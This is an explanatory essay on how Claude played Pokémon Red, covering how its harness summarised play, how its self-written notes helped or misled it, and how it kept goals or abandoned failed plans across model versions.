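# David Hershey on memory and long-horizon planning in Claude Plays Pokémon

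## How Claude played Pokémon and what each summary lost

Claude Plays Pokémon is an experiment in which Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, plays the 1996 Game Boy game Pokémon Red. David Hershey, a member of Anthropic's Applied AI team, started it as a side project in 2024, and Anthropic began streaming it on the video site Twitch in February 2025. The player walks through a fictional region, catches and trains creatures, and earns a badge for beating each of eight bosses called gym leaders. A final series of battles follows the eighth badge. Claude first reached the end of the game in May 2026.

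The experiment is useful because it is long. A game takes Claude tens of thousands of steps. In each step, which Hershey usually calls an "action", the model reasons and then presses one or more buttons. A language model can take into account only a limited amount of text and images at once. This limit is its context window, and it is measured in tokens, which are pieces of words. A whole game of Pokémon does not fit in the context window, so what Claude knows at step 10,000 about the first thousand steps depends largely on what it wrote down along the way.

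### Why a game

Hershey began the project in June 2024, he said in MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), a podcast interview from the stream's first days. He worked with Anthropic's customers, many of whom were building agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. He needed somewhere to practice building agents himself and picked the most enjoyable place he could think of. A colleague had already tried connecting Claude to Pokémon. Hershey experimented with a few published frameworks, including Voyager, which researchers had built for Minecraft, and then wrote his own because he learns by building things.

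Hershey also had a research reason for having Claude play Pokémon. He told Engadget, for *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, that he wanted to understand how Claude copes when it has to work for a very long time. Most tests of language models can't measure this because they mark individual answers right or wrong. Hershey's examples were MMLU and GPQA, two standard sets of exam questions. Ten hours of work is much harder to mark, but Pokémon has clear milestones, such as beating a gym leader, which Hershey roughly estimated might happen after ten hours. Inside Anthropic, the game became a measure of how long a model could stay coherent while it took in new information and changed its approach. Hershey's colleague Dianne Na Penn similarly told The Information that multiple-choice questions cannot establish how well a model pursues a goal.

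A long-horizon task is one whose goal takes hours or days to reach, through steps that depend on earlier ones. Pokémon badges are a rather coarse measure of success at such a task. Earning a badge is good evidence that Claude played coherently for some hours, but a missing badge is much harder to interpret, since Claude might have forgotten something, misread the screen or planned badly.

Hershey said that Anthropic had not trained Claude to play Pokémon, and that he wanted to keep it that way to see how a model handles a new environment. But Claude was already familiar with the names of the gym leaders and the order in which to fight them, Engadget reported.

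### From the first house to the third badge

Early versions made little progress. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the game begins. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, left the house and wandered around. That October, an upgraded 3.5 Sonnet got its first Pokémon. Hershey considered making the project public then, since colleagues were already following the clips he posted in an internal Slack channel. He decided against it because the show would have lasted about twelve hours and little would have happened.

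Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, won three badges. Anthropic announced on social media, in a post Futurism reproduced, that the model beat the first gym leader within hours and the second some days later. In *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025), Julian Bradshaw, an outside observer of the stream, used Anthropic's graph to examine this progress more closely. The third badge took about 35,000 steps, which Bradshaw estimated at perhaps 140 hours of play. By the figure Bradshaw used, an average person finishes the entire game in 26 hours. Some readers doubted that figure because it comes from people who play a lot of video games, but Claude is still very slow even after a generous correction.

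Hershey kept reworking the software around Claude between releases, so comparing them doesn't perfectly isolate how much of the improvement came from the model. But he told Engadget that he had spent an "ungodly number of hours" tinkering just to get an early version out of the house and as far as the professor who hands out the first Pokémon. Since that much work produced so little progress, tinkering alone probably doesn't explain the three badges.

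Hershey still defended the game as a test in January 2026. He told the Wall Street Journal that it gave Anthropic a way to evaluate a model quantitatively and was far less constrained than Pong and other games that earlier researchers had used, according to iPhone in Canada's *Why Your Childhood Pokémon Games Are the Newest Test for Advanced AI*. He also credited much of the recent progress to the surrounding software, including memory systems that retain details from earlier in the game. By then OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini had both completed the original game, with different setups, while Claude Opus 4.5 was still trying, according to another digest of the Journal's article in *Anthropic updates Claude’s founding document*. Hershey was also applying what he had learned to customers' systems.

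### One cycle of play

Engineers call that surrounding software a harness. It shows the model the game, carries out its button presses and manages its memory. The version Hershey described to MLOps Community around the launch was fairly simple, and he had been removing parts from it.

Claude starts each step with a short prompt telling it that it is playing Pokémon. The prompt also contains the knowledge base, a set of notes that Claude writes, edits and deletes itself. After that comes the record of recent play. Claude reasons about the situation, often for a paragraph or more, and then uses one of three tools:

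- The first presses buttons: A, B, Start, Select and the four directions.
- Another changes the knowledge base, by adding a section or editing one.
- The last, Navigator, takes a point on the current screen and walks the character there if it can. Hershey added it because Claude saw the screen poorly and misjudged where it stood in relation to where it wanted to go.

After a button press, the harness sends Claude a screenshot and a small amount of data from the game's memory, such as the character's location. Claude uses these to choose its next action, the harness carries it out, and the loop repeats. Hershey's public starter code, *Claude Plays Pokemon*, runs on the same loop.

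Claude had a little more help than Hershey suggested when he called Navigator the only real simplification he made for it. He told Engadget that the data from the game's memory was there to stop Claude from getting confused when it misread the screen, and Bradshaw mentions a second copy of Claude that helped maintain the knowledge base.

Every 30 steps, the harness has Claude write a short summary that replaces the detailed record of those steps. Hershey compared this cycle to an accordion. He said he kept a separate knowledge base for information Claude would need over longer stretches, because a summary that tried to hold everything would grow too long. He said he didn't know whether this was the best arrangement.

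### Why condensing costs something

The difficulty with this design can be put as a short argument:

1. Over a long game, the record of play outgrows the context window.
2. The harness must therefore replace old parts of the record with something shorter.
3. A shorter text leaves details out, and Claude has to write it before later play has shown which details matter.
4. Claude's later decisions rest partly on what the text kept.
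5. So some later decisions will go wrong for lack of a detail that Claude once had in front of it.

The first two premises are Hershey's own, but the third and fourth are inferred from how the harness worked and should not be attributed to him.

Premise two needs a qualification, because a harness can also discard old steps without summarizing them. OpenAI calls this trimming in a guide for developers, and says it keeps recent steps word for word and avoids "summary drift", the gradual distortion of facts as a model keeps rewriting them. But trimming loses everything beyond the last few steps. That makes it worse for a game that lasts days, so Hershey's choice of summaries looks right even with the drift.

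The argument depends mostly on premise three. Suppose Claude is in Mt. Moon, a cave between the first and second gyms. It climbs a ladder, finds a closed-off pocket of rock and climbs back down. Twenty steps later, it writes a summary saying that it is in Mt. Moon, is looking for the exit and has a team in fair health. It leaves out the ladder, which doesn't seem worth mentioning now that Claude has moved on. A person might well have written the same summary. Three hundred steps later, Claude passes the ladder again and needs to know that it leads to a dead end. Being more careful about accuracy would not have helped, because everything in the summary was true. To include the ladder, Claude would have had to guess that it would come back.

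Once the harness had cleared a step, none of Claude's three tools could bring it back. This limit comes from the design, and other builders have avoided it. *Building an internal agent* describes saving the old context as a file whenever the system condenses it, so that the agent can look up whatever the summary dropped. The argument is therefore weaker for agents in general, but the file helps only when the agent has some reason to look.

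### 563 summaries

During the podcast, Hershey read the step count off the stream, which showed 16,884 steps in about three days. At 30 steps per summary, that implies about 563 summaries, or roughly one every eight minutes.

When a detail exists only in the summaries, each new summary must carry it over from the last. If the detail has a chance *p* of surviving each summary, and the losses are independent, its chance of surviving *n* summaries is *pⁿ*. The values of *p* below are made up for illustration, not measured in Claude's play.

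| Summaries | Steps | Approximate playing time | Survival if *p* = 99% | Survival if *p* = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2,400 | 10 hours | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 13 hours | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 563 | 16,884 | 3 days | 0.003 | 0.57 |

Even with a 99% chance of surviving each summary, a detail is more likely than not to be gone after ten hours, the length of time Hershey associated with one gym leader. After three days, the chance that it remains is about 3 in 1,000. Bradshaw reports that Claude spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon on its second run, or around 650 summaries at Bradshaw's estimate of 10,000 steps in 40 hours.

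The last column matters as much as the one beside it, because cutting the loss from one in a hundred to one in a thousand raises the three-day figure from almost nothing to better than even. Anthropic now tells developers that compaction, its name for this kind of summarizing, lets an agent carry on with "minimal performance degradation". That may well be true of a task with two or three compactions, but over hundreds of them the result depends on how small the degradation from each one is.

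Claude doesn't lose details at random, because it decides what goes into each summary and tends to keep whatever looks important. It restates the current goal every time, so the goal may never disappear. It probably drops a dead end or a minor character's remark at the first summary, long before losses can compound. Losses also come in groups, because a summary that leaves out one failed route likely leaves out the others. Claude can sometimes relearn a lost detail by walking up the ladder again, which takes extra steps. The table is therefore a bad forecast for any particular fact, but it shows how demanding the design is, because anything recorded only in the summaries has to look worth keeping several hundred times in a row.

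### Would a larger context window have solved it?

A bigger context window would have held more of the record, but even one million tokens would probably not have been enough for Hershey's whole run. In July 2026 a blogger had Claude Fable 5, a far stronger model, play the remake Pokémon FireRed through a minimal harness, and published the token counts in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. A typical turn added 1,071 tokens. If each of Hershey's 16,884 steps had added that few, the total would have been about 18 million. A one-million-token window would have filled after about 930 steps, so the harness would have had to condense the record about 18 times in three days.

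A large window would reduce the number of summaries from 563 to 18. With *p* at 99%, a detail would survive all 18 with probability 0.83. But *p* would be lower, because each summary would have to condense 930 steps instead of 30, and a text of the same length would leave out far more. The more certain advantage of a large window is that Claude can wait longer before choosing what to keep. In the Mt. Moon example, Claude would have come back to the ladder with the failed climb still in its context.

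A larger window would have helped, perhaps a lot, but builders have used little of the window available to them. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that played Pokémon with a model that could take in about a million tokens, but the agent still replaced its history with a summary every 100 turns. The blogger with Fable 5 did so every 20. Hershey's interval of 30 steps may also have been short for the window he had. At the blogger's rate, 30 steps would use about 32,000 tokens, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could hold 200,000, though its long reasoning may have made each step use more tokens.

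Cost is one reason to limit how much history the model keeps. The model processes the whole history again at every step, so letting the record grow to 930 steps before clearing it, instead of 30, means processing about 31 times as much old text over the same game. Builders can store processed text and reuse it at a discount, as the blogger did, but the ratio stays the same. Quality is another reason, because a detail can be in the context window and still not help the model. In Chroma's *Drew Breunig on the Origins of Context Engineering*, Breunig praised a large lab for admitting in an appendix that its system had trouble once the context grew very long.

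The Gemini agent sensibly used some of its extra context to keep its old summaries, whereas Hershey's design, as he described it, folded old material into new summaries. Once a detail is in one of the Gemini agent's summaries, it doesn't have to survive another rewrite, at least until the summaries themselves take up too much space. This directly reduces the losses that build up over repeated rewrites and may help more than a longer raw record, but it can't preserve a detail that never got into a summary, such as the ladder.

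### What the game itself stores

Another reason the loss might not matter much is that Pokémon Red keeps its own record of the badges, team, items and character's position, and a summary can't change that record. If Claude forgot everything it had done, its character would still be standing in the same spot with the same badges, and the harness would tell Claude the character's location.

This is a good objection, and it explains how Claude could make any progress despite what the summaries lost. Claude also has knowledge from training, which summaries can't erase. 141 turns before the game gave Fable 5 one errand, the model had already written down which city to visit and whom to talk to, as the blogger found when reading its reasoning. Together, the game's records and the model's general knowledge of Pokémon keep the broad outline of a playthrough fairly safe.

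But the game stores only the results of Claude's actions. A wall looks the same after Claude has bumped into it forty times, and the game keeps no list of tunnels explored in vain or theories that turned out false. These failures appear only in Claude's record of play, and they are easy to leave out of a summary because they change nothing on the screen.

Bradshaw saw a lot of behavior that could come from information lost in the summaries. Claude went around Mt. Moon in loops, tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten and searched solid walls for exits. Its second run ended at 35,000 steps because it kept entering the same buildings and never worked out that it had to talk to a character named Bill. The summaries may not explain all of this. When Claude repeats a mistake within 30 steps, the first attempt may still be in its context, in which case the cause must be something else,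 such as its poor eyesight or its planning. Bradshaw blamed weak planning as well as weak memory. Forgetting is a plausible cause of the longer loops, but even there a viewer can't easily tell whether Claude has lost the record of a failure or is ignoring it.

Failed ideas therefore belonged in the knowledge base, outside the chain of summaries. Early in the Fable 5 run, for example, the character ran into a ledge while heading north, and Claude searched along it until it found a gap. It then wrote in its notes that ledges can be crossed only downward. The note outlasted dozens of summaries, and Claude never struggled with a ledge again. For this to work, Claude had to recognize that the lesson was worth recording, and the lesson had to be correct.

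## How Claude's own notes misled it

Hershey added the knowledge base so that the summaries wouldn't have to hold everything. In an interview with MLOps Community, he gave the example of storing a rule about which types of attack beat which Pokémon. Such a rule is useful for the whole game, but Hershey was "literally not sure" that a knowledge base was the best way to keep it.

Notes in Claude's knowledge base last longer than its summaries, whether or not they are true, so the knowledge base preserves Claude's mistakes as well as its discoveries. At times Claude failed to write a fact down, wrote down something false, deleted a true note, or left a true note unused. Nearly all the evidence for these errors comes from viewers and independent developers, not from Hershey.

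### Facts Claude never wrote down

An anonymous developer ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Hershey's public starter code and described the results in *Research Notes*. Claude would see a Pokémon Center, the building where players heal their team, and later forget it had seen one. The developer then added a tool for attaching permanent labels to points on the map. The tool helped a little, but Claude used it only after "aggressive coaching" in the prompt, including an instruction to label each door or staircase after going through it.

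The developer's explanation is that models have no sense of how long a task took. A person who has spent two days on a puzzle knows that the solution is worth writing down. Claude reaches the solution with only a summary and the most recent steps in its context, so a puzzle that took 5,000 steps can look much like one that took 50. If that is right, Claude is liable to leave out of its notes the facts that would take longest to find again.

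### False notes

A false note can do more harm than a missing one because it can stop Claude from looking. In Cerulean City, Claude marked a building called the Trashed House as "explored" without having seen the back half. The way out was there, and Claude failed to find it for days, according to *Research Notes*. Without the note, it might well have wandered back in. Later, an instruction to walk "up the gangplank" of a ship led Claude to write down that it should press up near the ship, when it needed to go down.

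Some false notes lasted only a few steps. michaelyliu6, a blogger who analyzed the early harness, reproduces an entry that places the character at the entrance to Cerulean's Pokémon Center. The character was outside an ordinary house, which Claude worked out when it tried to go in and nothing happened. Claude had no such chance to discover that a place was wrongly marked "explored", because the note gave it a reason to stay away.

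False notes could also accumulate. A commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* wrote that, by the end of the run in which Claude never talked to Bill, the knowledge base consisted almost entirely of false claims about Claude's progress and how to advance. Claude kept searching the southern wall of Cerulean City.

Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, had its worst trouble in the mansion on Cinnabar Island in late 2025 and early 2026. It had to find a key in a building where pressing a switch opens some barriers and closes others. Viewers reported that Claude couldn't connect its switch presses with the state of the barriers, and that it kept making mistakes and writing them into its notes. The mansion took 112,000 steps, nearly half of the 230,000 on the counter while Claude was stuck at its next major obstacle, Victory Road, the cave before the final battles.

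Even an accurate note can become false in a place like this. If Claude writes "The north door is open," the next press of a switch makes the note wrong. To stay accurate, a note would have to state a rule, such as which doors open together, and Claude could learn that rule only by seeing correctly what each press did. We can't tell from the viewers' account which steps Claude lost to bad notes and which it lost to bad observation.

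### True notes that Claude deleted

During its third run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was partway through the Mt. Moon cave when all its Pokémon fainted. The game returned it to the last Pokémon Center it had visited, which was on the near side of the cave. Claude wrongly concluded that it was on the far side and deleted all its notes on routes through Mt. Moon, according to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* and Engadget.

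The deletion made sense given what Claude believed, since someone who has left a maze for good no longer needs the map. But the belief was false, and Claude lost a whole set of true notes because of it. By then the harness had a new memory system that let Claude archive files as well as edit them, but this didn't protect the files when Claude chose to delete them.

Opus 4.6 lost a valuable note without any such misunderstanding. In Victory Road it had to push boulders onto floor switches, and it often dismissed a switch as decoration even when it noticed that the tile looked different. One viewer recalled that Claude once wrote down what a switch looked like, that the note helped with later puzzles, and that Claude then deleted it in an overzealous cleanup of its memory. This is a single viewer's recollection, but it is easy to believe, because Claude has to prune its notes to save space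 in the prompt, and a model that keeps mistaking the tile for decoration is likely to consider a description of it expendable.

### True notes that Claude ignored

In the clearest case of Claude not using a note it had, it recorded that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through an eastern wall, then tried the wall again every time it saw it. The example comes from the same commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* who described the knowledge base full of falsehoods.

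The commenter also noticed that Claude tended to visit the places its notes mentioned most. Once, it reached a ladder it had rarely found before, then immediately ran back to check one it had already seen hundreds of times. This suggests that a note warning Claude about a dead end may draw it there, because the model sees the place mentioned again at every step.

Claude can also neglect notes it has already written. In *the blackout strategy*, justismills described a version of the harness that let Claude load and unload separate files of notes. After the blackout in Mt. Moon, Claude wrote a new strategy file and used it at the expense of all the others.

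### How a guess becomes a premise

Hershey told Engadget that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would still make a guess, believe it for hours and make "dumb decisions in the meanwhile". Earlier models, he said, would go on doing that more or less forever. He was describing the behavior, and in that interview he didn't trace it to the notes. The following steps are an inference from how the harness worked, with the Mt. Moon case as justismills tells it:

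1. Claude sees something ambiguous and guesses. It woke up at a Pokémon Center and guessed that it had passed the cave.
2. It writes the guess down as a fact. Claude added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of achieved goals.
3. At the next summary, the harness clears the detailed record of what happened. The evidence behind the guess is mostly gone, but the note remains.
4. Later steps read the note alongside true ones, such as the badge Claude had won, with nothing to tell them apart.
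5. Claude fits new evidence to the note. When it found itself in Mt. Moon again, it concluded that it had gone backwards.

Claude then compounded the mistake by writing down a route to Cerulean City that avoided the cave and treating it as "confirmed". No such route exists, but the error is understandable because the game uses the name Route 4 for the road on both sides of Mt. Moon. To get back to its imaginary route, Claude let its whole team faint on purpose at least eight times in a row. Each time, it woke up at the Pokémon Center and counted this as a success, so the plan seemed to be working even though Claude was making no progress.

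Google saw a similar problem in its own Pokémon agent. *Gemini 2.5* uses the term "context poisoning" for cases where misinformation about the game gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary, and can take a very long time to undo. Correcting one entry may not be enough if others repeat the mistake.

The loss of evidence in step three may matter less than it first appears. *Research Notes* reports that OpenAI's model o3 recorded the position of some Poké Balls slightly wrong and kept acting on the mistake for hundreds of actions, even though the screen showed that the balls weren't there. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes a small model, not Claude, that wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and relied on this over the live screen for more than 1,800 turns. Clearing the record makes a false note harder to check,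 but these models didn't correct their notes even with the evidence on screen. *Research Notes* judges Claude 3.7 noticeably better at this than o3 or Gemini, since it would occasionally declare its own earlier assertions to be nonsense.

Claude's instructions may have made it more likely to believe false notes. According to michaelyliu6, Anthropic said the system prompt included reminders that Claude shouldn't trust its own knowledge and should use the knowledge base. These reminders made sense because Claude's memories of the game are often wrong or come from another version. But a model that follows them will tend to trust a false note even when its general knowledge of Pokémon is right.

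The blogger's remedy was to tell the model that its notes are "your own past guesses, not ground truth", and that it should re-test any note saying it is stuck. This is easy to do and seems sensible, but it wouldn't obviously have helped in Mt. Moon, where the harm came from Claude writing that it had succeeded. Telling Claude to re-test every note would cover that case, but then the notes would save it very little work.

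### The Safari Zone

Claude's notes could also work very well. In the week Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Hershey told The Information that he suspected the model wouldn't finish the game. He thought that even if it got out of Mt. Moon, it would really struggle with the Safari Zone, a park that the player must get through in a limited number of steps. "Optimal pathing is not what we're good at yet," he said.

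Viewers were still dreading the Safari Zone when Opus 4.5 reached it, but Opus 4.5 finished in only about 8,000 steps. Viewers credited its fairly disciplined, exhaustive search and better note-taking. Claude came out with Surf, a move for crossing water, but left behind the gold teeth it needed to trade for Strength, a move for pushing boulders. Much later, when it realized it needed Strength, it used its stored notes to get back quickly.

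Opus 4.5's result doesn't contradict Hershey's forecast, which was about 3.7 Sonnet, a model that never got that far. But it does suggest that good notes can partly make up for the weakness he identified, because running out of steps matters less if Claude remembers where it has already looked.

The same model needed 14 times as many steps in the Cinnabar mansion. One likely reason is that the paths in the Safari Zone stay the same between visits, so a correct note remains correct and each trip can add to the last. In the mansion, Claude had to track something that changed whenever it pressed a switch, and it was bad at seeing the change.

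Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* includes some notes by Opus 4.6 that are much better than the one about the eastern wall. In one, Claude recorded that a particular wall was solid, listing the coordinates it had tested and the step at which it confirmed this. In another, it wrote that different entrances to a maze of spinning tiles lead to different places, so it should try them all. These are lessons from failure, which the game doesn't store, and they are specific enough for Claude to use or check at a later step. Anthropic chose these notes to illustrate progress, so we can't judge the average note from them. According to the viewer, Opus 4.6 also deleted its description of the switch.

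### Critic Claude

Viewers came to know the second copy of Claude in Hershey's harness as Critic Claude. In the early version that michaelyliu6 describes, Critic Claude checked the knowledge base after each summary for contradictions, outdated entries and missing details. The harness then passed this feedback to the Claude that was playing.

In Mt. Moon the critic at first made things worse by strongly reinforcing the belief that Claude had already cleared the cave, justismills reports. Claude got out after about 69 hours, and a commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* credited the critic with recognizing that Claude was in a loop. That was slightly faster than the previous run's 78 hours, despite the blackouts, but one run of each is weak evidence about the new memory system or the critic.

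The critic's two effects are compatible. A reviewer that relies on Claude's own notes and summaries has little independent evidence about which side of a cave the character is on. If the notes are consistent, it may find nothing to correct. Repetition is easier to catch, because eight blackouts in a row look suspicious regardless of what Claude wrote about Mt. Moon. This explanation is an inference, but it fits what happened elsewhere. *Research Notes* reports that a critic added to the starter code was sometimes very helpful for getting a model out of loops, but occasionally picked up a hallucination from the main conversation and perpetuated it. The developer judged that the critic helped more than it hurt, but reported no controlled comparison. Google's agent had a similar helper, and *Gemini 2.5* names it as one source of the agent's fixations.

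One reader of justismills proposed checking plans differently, by giving Claude the plan with almost no other context and asking whether it sounds good. A reviewer that hadn't seen the notes couldn't inherit errors from them. It would probably have objected to fainting eight times in a row, but it might not have caught the underlying mistake about the route. Claude knew from training that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City, and sometimes took this to mean there was a way around the cave.

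The harness no longer had a critic when Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, according to *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. Opus 4.7 was a far stronger player than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its success doesn't show whether the critic helped the earlier model.

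## Keeping a goal and giving up a failed plan

A player with accurate notes can still lose days by choosing the wrong thing to try, or by sticking with it long after it has failed. To cross Mt. Moon, a player must remember that the aim is to reach the far side, choose a subgoal that brings this closer, such as climbing a particular ladder, and notice when that choice isn't working. Hershey doesn't divide the problem into these three abilities, but the division is useful because Claude was much better at remembering its goal than at the other two.

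Hershey's main remark about noticing failure, made to Engadget, was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "spends less time stuck on assumptions" than earlier models, though it could still act on a false guess for hours. Around the launch, he told MLOps Community that Claude would do "something really stupid for a while" and then solve the problem. That is a big improvement on never solving it, but people who had not watched the older models saw only the hours of bad decisions. Hershey gave no measurements, so the comparison rests on his impression from watching each model play.

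### Two ways to be lost in Mt. Moon

On its second run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 78 hours to get through Mt. Moon. It kept looking for an exit, so it hadn't forgotten the goal, but it repeatedly chose bad routes. According to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, it always took the obvious route, which was a trap, over the correct one because the trap was closer. Hershey also saw the cave as a lesson about route-finding, and his remark to The Information about "optimal pathing" referred to Mt. Moon.

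People get stuck in this game too. The Information's reporter had the same trouble in Mt. Moon at age eight, and one reader of *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* couldn't work out as a child how to leave the first room, where the player has to stand on the carpet and press down. Julian Bradshaw replied that people are much better at getting unstuck because they try new things and learn more from their mistakes. Later models improved on the Mt. Moon stretch. Viewers put Opus 4.5's time there at about 1,000 steps, compared with roughly 19,500 for the earlier 78 hours at the pace Bradshaw estimated.

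On the third run, Claude began letting its whole team faint on purpose. Engadget counted this way of escaping the cave among the model's more novel solutions. Viewers who followed Claude's reasoning thought it was deluded, because Claude was acting on the false belief that it had already crossed Mt. Moon.

Both descriptions are partly right. Claude had come up with a tactic that reliably got it out of the cave, but on the side where it had come in. It judged the tactic by whether it woke up at the Pokémon Center, when it should have checked whether it was any closer to Cerulean City. According to one viewer, Claude sometimes fainted when it was already well on the way to the real exit.

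The same viewer put the chance of Claude ever questioning its belief at practically zero, but Claude eventually reached Cerulean City. This fits Hershey's description of a model that stays wrong for hours but not forever, although the critic may have helped.

### When Claude ran out of ideas

In the second run, Claude got through Mt. Moon but never worked out that it had to talk to Bill, which ended the run. Claude complained that the game might be broken, which suggests it had noticed it was not making progress, yet it went back to the same few actions.

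*On Getting Unstuck*, an essay by a game player written after Claude first finished Pokémon Red, distinguishes holding a wrong assumption from coming up with too few options. The fainting tactic came from a wrong assumption. The Bill failure looks more like a shortage of options, though the false claims that had filled Claude's knowledge base by then may have kept it from thinking of better ones. Noticing failure doesn't help much when a player has nothing else to try. The essay also mentions a version of Claude that wrote a formal letter asking for the game to be reset.

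After visiting Bill, the player has to leave Cerulean City by going through a house and down a path. GamesRadar+'s *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red* reported that Claude spent dozens of hours looking for this way out. Claude finally got through the house, but then carelessly jumped down a ledge and trapped itself in the city again, even though its goal and subgoal were both right that time.

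Claude also had trouble working toward two things at once. A friend of Bradshaw's, quoted in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, observed that it could either train its Pokémon or move forward, but couldn't do some training along the way. It would fight a little while the team was healthy, then stop as soon as the team took moderate damage. It also wouldn't decide that a badly hurt team had no chance of getting through and use the team's remaining strength for training before turning back. In both cases Claude failed to choose a subgoal that served the larger plan, though it may have remembered that it needed stronger Pokémon.

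### 50,000 steps in Silph Co.

Opus 4.5 was better at noticing loops and used its notes more effectively, yet it spent just over 50,000 steps in Silph Co., an office building with many floors. It had played the whole game up to that point in about 29,000 steps. It needed the Card Key, which opens the building's locked doors and lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way spot.

Viewers reported that Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless. It spent weeks rechecking the floors. It rarely noticed the key, and when it did, it often mistook the key for an unimportant character. Many viewers had given up hope by the time Claude picked up the key, and they couldn't identify why it did.

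Claude had the right goal and a sensible subgoal, which was to find the key, but it was wrong about what the key would look like. Searching another floor couldn't correct that, because Claude would reject the key there too. After a few complete searches, the most likely explanation was that Claude was looking for the wrong kind of thing, rather than that it had missed a room. To conclude this, it needed to remember how many searches it had made and what it had ruled out in each.

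### Opus 4.7 leaves too soon

Opus 4.7 often had the opposite problem. When it ran into difficulty in a dungeon, it tended to do something else. Viewers thought this helped when it meant trying a new tactic inside a puzzle, but it wasted time when Claude left a puzzle it could have solved by staying.

In Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, Opus 4.7 ran into difficulty and left to get Flash, a move that lights up the cave for a human player. Claude didn't need it, because the harness already marked the squares where the character could walk. One viewer thought that the tunnel was no harder for Opus 4.7 than for earlier models and that Claude should have kept going. The same viewer plotted when Claude entered and left each dungeon and found that it did many more unrelated tasks in between than on other runs. Claude was working on several parts of the game in parallel and walking back and forth between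 them.

It is hard to tell how much this slowed Opus 4.7 down, because the harness let it press more buttons per step than earlier models could, which makes its step count look better. Viewers also disagree about its temperament. One praised its ability to break out of loops but still found it a bit more stubborn than Opus 4.6.

Opus 4.7 may have benefited from being unable to quit a cave with Dig, a move that takes the player straight out. Earlier Claudes often had Dig, and *On Getting Unstuck* lists a run in which Claude used it to return to the entrance of Mt. Moon over and over. Opus 4.7 had no Pokémon that could learn it. To save space, it threw away the item that teaches the move. Some viewers considered this lucky, because digging out of Victory Road would have reset the puzzles there. Another viewer thought digging out would only have wasted time, since Claude's notes were good enough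 for it to solve the puzzles again quickly.

### When to stay and when to leave

More persistence would have helped Opus 4.7 in Rock Tunnel but hurt the Claude that kept fainting. Opus 4.5 needed to give up in one place and persist in another. It spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, circling Erika's gym and trying to cut through the roof, then gave up and went to the Team Rocket Hideout. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it almost immediately found the tree it had to cut down. In Silph Co., however, leaving wouldn't have produced the key, and Opus 4.5 eventually got it because it was willing to keep going for weeks.

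A simple calculation shows why the same run of failures can justify either choice. Suppose Claude begins with a confidence *q* that its plan can work, and that a workable plan succeeds on each try with probability *s*. If the tries are independent, then after *n* failures the chance that the plan is workable is

*q*(1 − *s*)ⁿ / [*q*(1 − *s*)ⁿ + 1 − *q*].

If *q* is 90% and a workable plan should succeed half the time, five failures lower Claude's confidence in the plan to 22%. If a workable plan should succeed only one time in ten, as with a hard maze, five failures lower it only to 84%. Claude should probably abandon the first plan and continue with the second. The numbers are invented, but they show that a player can't learn much from being stuck without knowing how hard the task should be.

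The formula also shows how forgetting can make a player stubborn. Suppose Claude tries the maze five times between summaries, and each summary leaves out the failures. Its confidence in the plan then returns to 90% after each summary and never falls below 84%. After 100 failures, a player with a full record would put the chance that the plan can work at about 1 in 4,000.

This gives some support to a guess by a reader of *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, who wanted to separate memory, vision and "executive function", meaning the ability to plan and prioritize. The reader guessed that Claude's executive function might not be bad at all, and that its poor memory made it look worse. Viewers' impression that Opus 4.5 escaped loops mainly by noticing repetition within its context window fits this guess. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because Claude also retried the eastern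 wall in Mt. Moon when it had a note available that the wall had no passage.

Real attempts aren't independent either. Claude learns almost nothing from pressing against the same wall for the fortieth time, but may learn a lot from trying a different one. So it needs to know how many different things it has tried, and roughly how soon a good plan should have worked. It also needs to know what else it could do and what it would have to redo if it left, including the walk back and any puzzle that resets. At Erika's gym, Claude had other useful work available and lost little by leaving, but in Rock Tunnel it gained nothing from the trip for Flash.

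Boredom can help people give up a failed plan. It is a crude signal, but it builds up without anyone having to write it down. One viewer remarked that a person who is stuck soon gets restless and explores in every direction, while Claude would stand still, think for a long time, move one square and think again.

### Could Claude simply not see?

Poor vision, rather than poor planning, might explain many of these failures. Hershey built the Navigator tool because he thought Claude saw badly, and he told MLOps Community that the model was still not good at "actually seeing the screen". Engadget's reporter went further, calling poor vision one of the primary reasons for Claude's struggles, but did not quote Hershey as saying so.

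Engadget also pointed out that Claude receives no images while its character is moving. It doesn't hear the character bump into a tree either. A person knows at once that a move has failed, but Claude has to work it out from the next screenshot and the location data. Poor vision therefore makes it harder for Claude to notice failure as well as to navigate.

Victory Road, with its boulders and floor switches, is the best evidence for the eyesight explanation. Two models stopped there. According to one detailed account by viewers, neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 could see the switches. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. This was less practical in the later, larger puzzles, and Claude began to doubt that there was a switch at all.

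Another viewer disputed this, saying that Opus 4.6 did notice that one tile looked different, as did Opus 4.5 as far as the viewer remembered. Opus 4.6 sometimes even suggested that the tile might be a switch, but more often it took the tile for decoration or for an item, which it had little interest in. It occasionally thought of finding the right tile before moving the boulder, but then got distracted by a ladder and went back to bumping into walls. The viewer blamed this mostly on poor reasoning, and partly on Claude not remembering what items look like.

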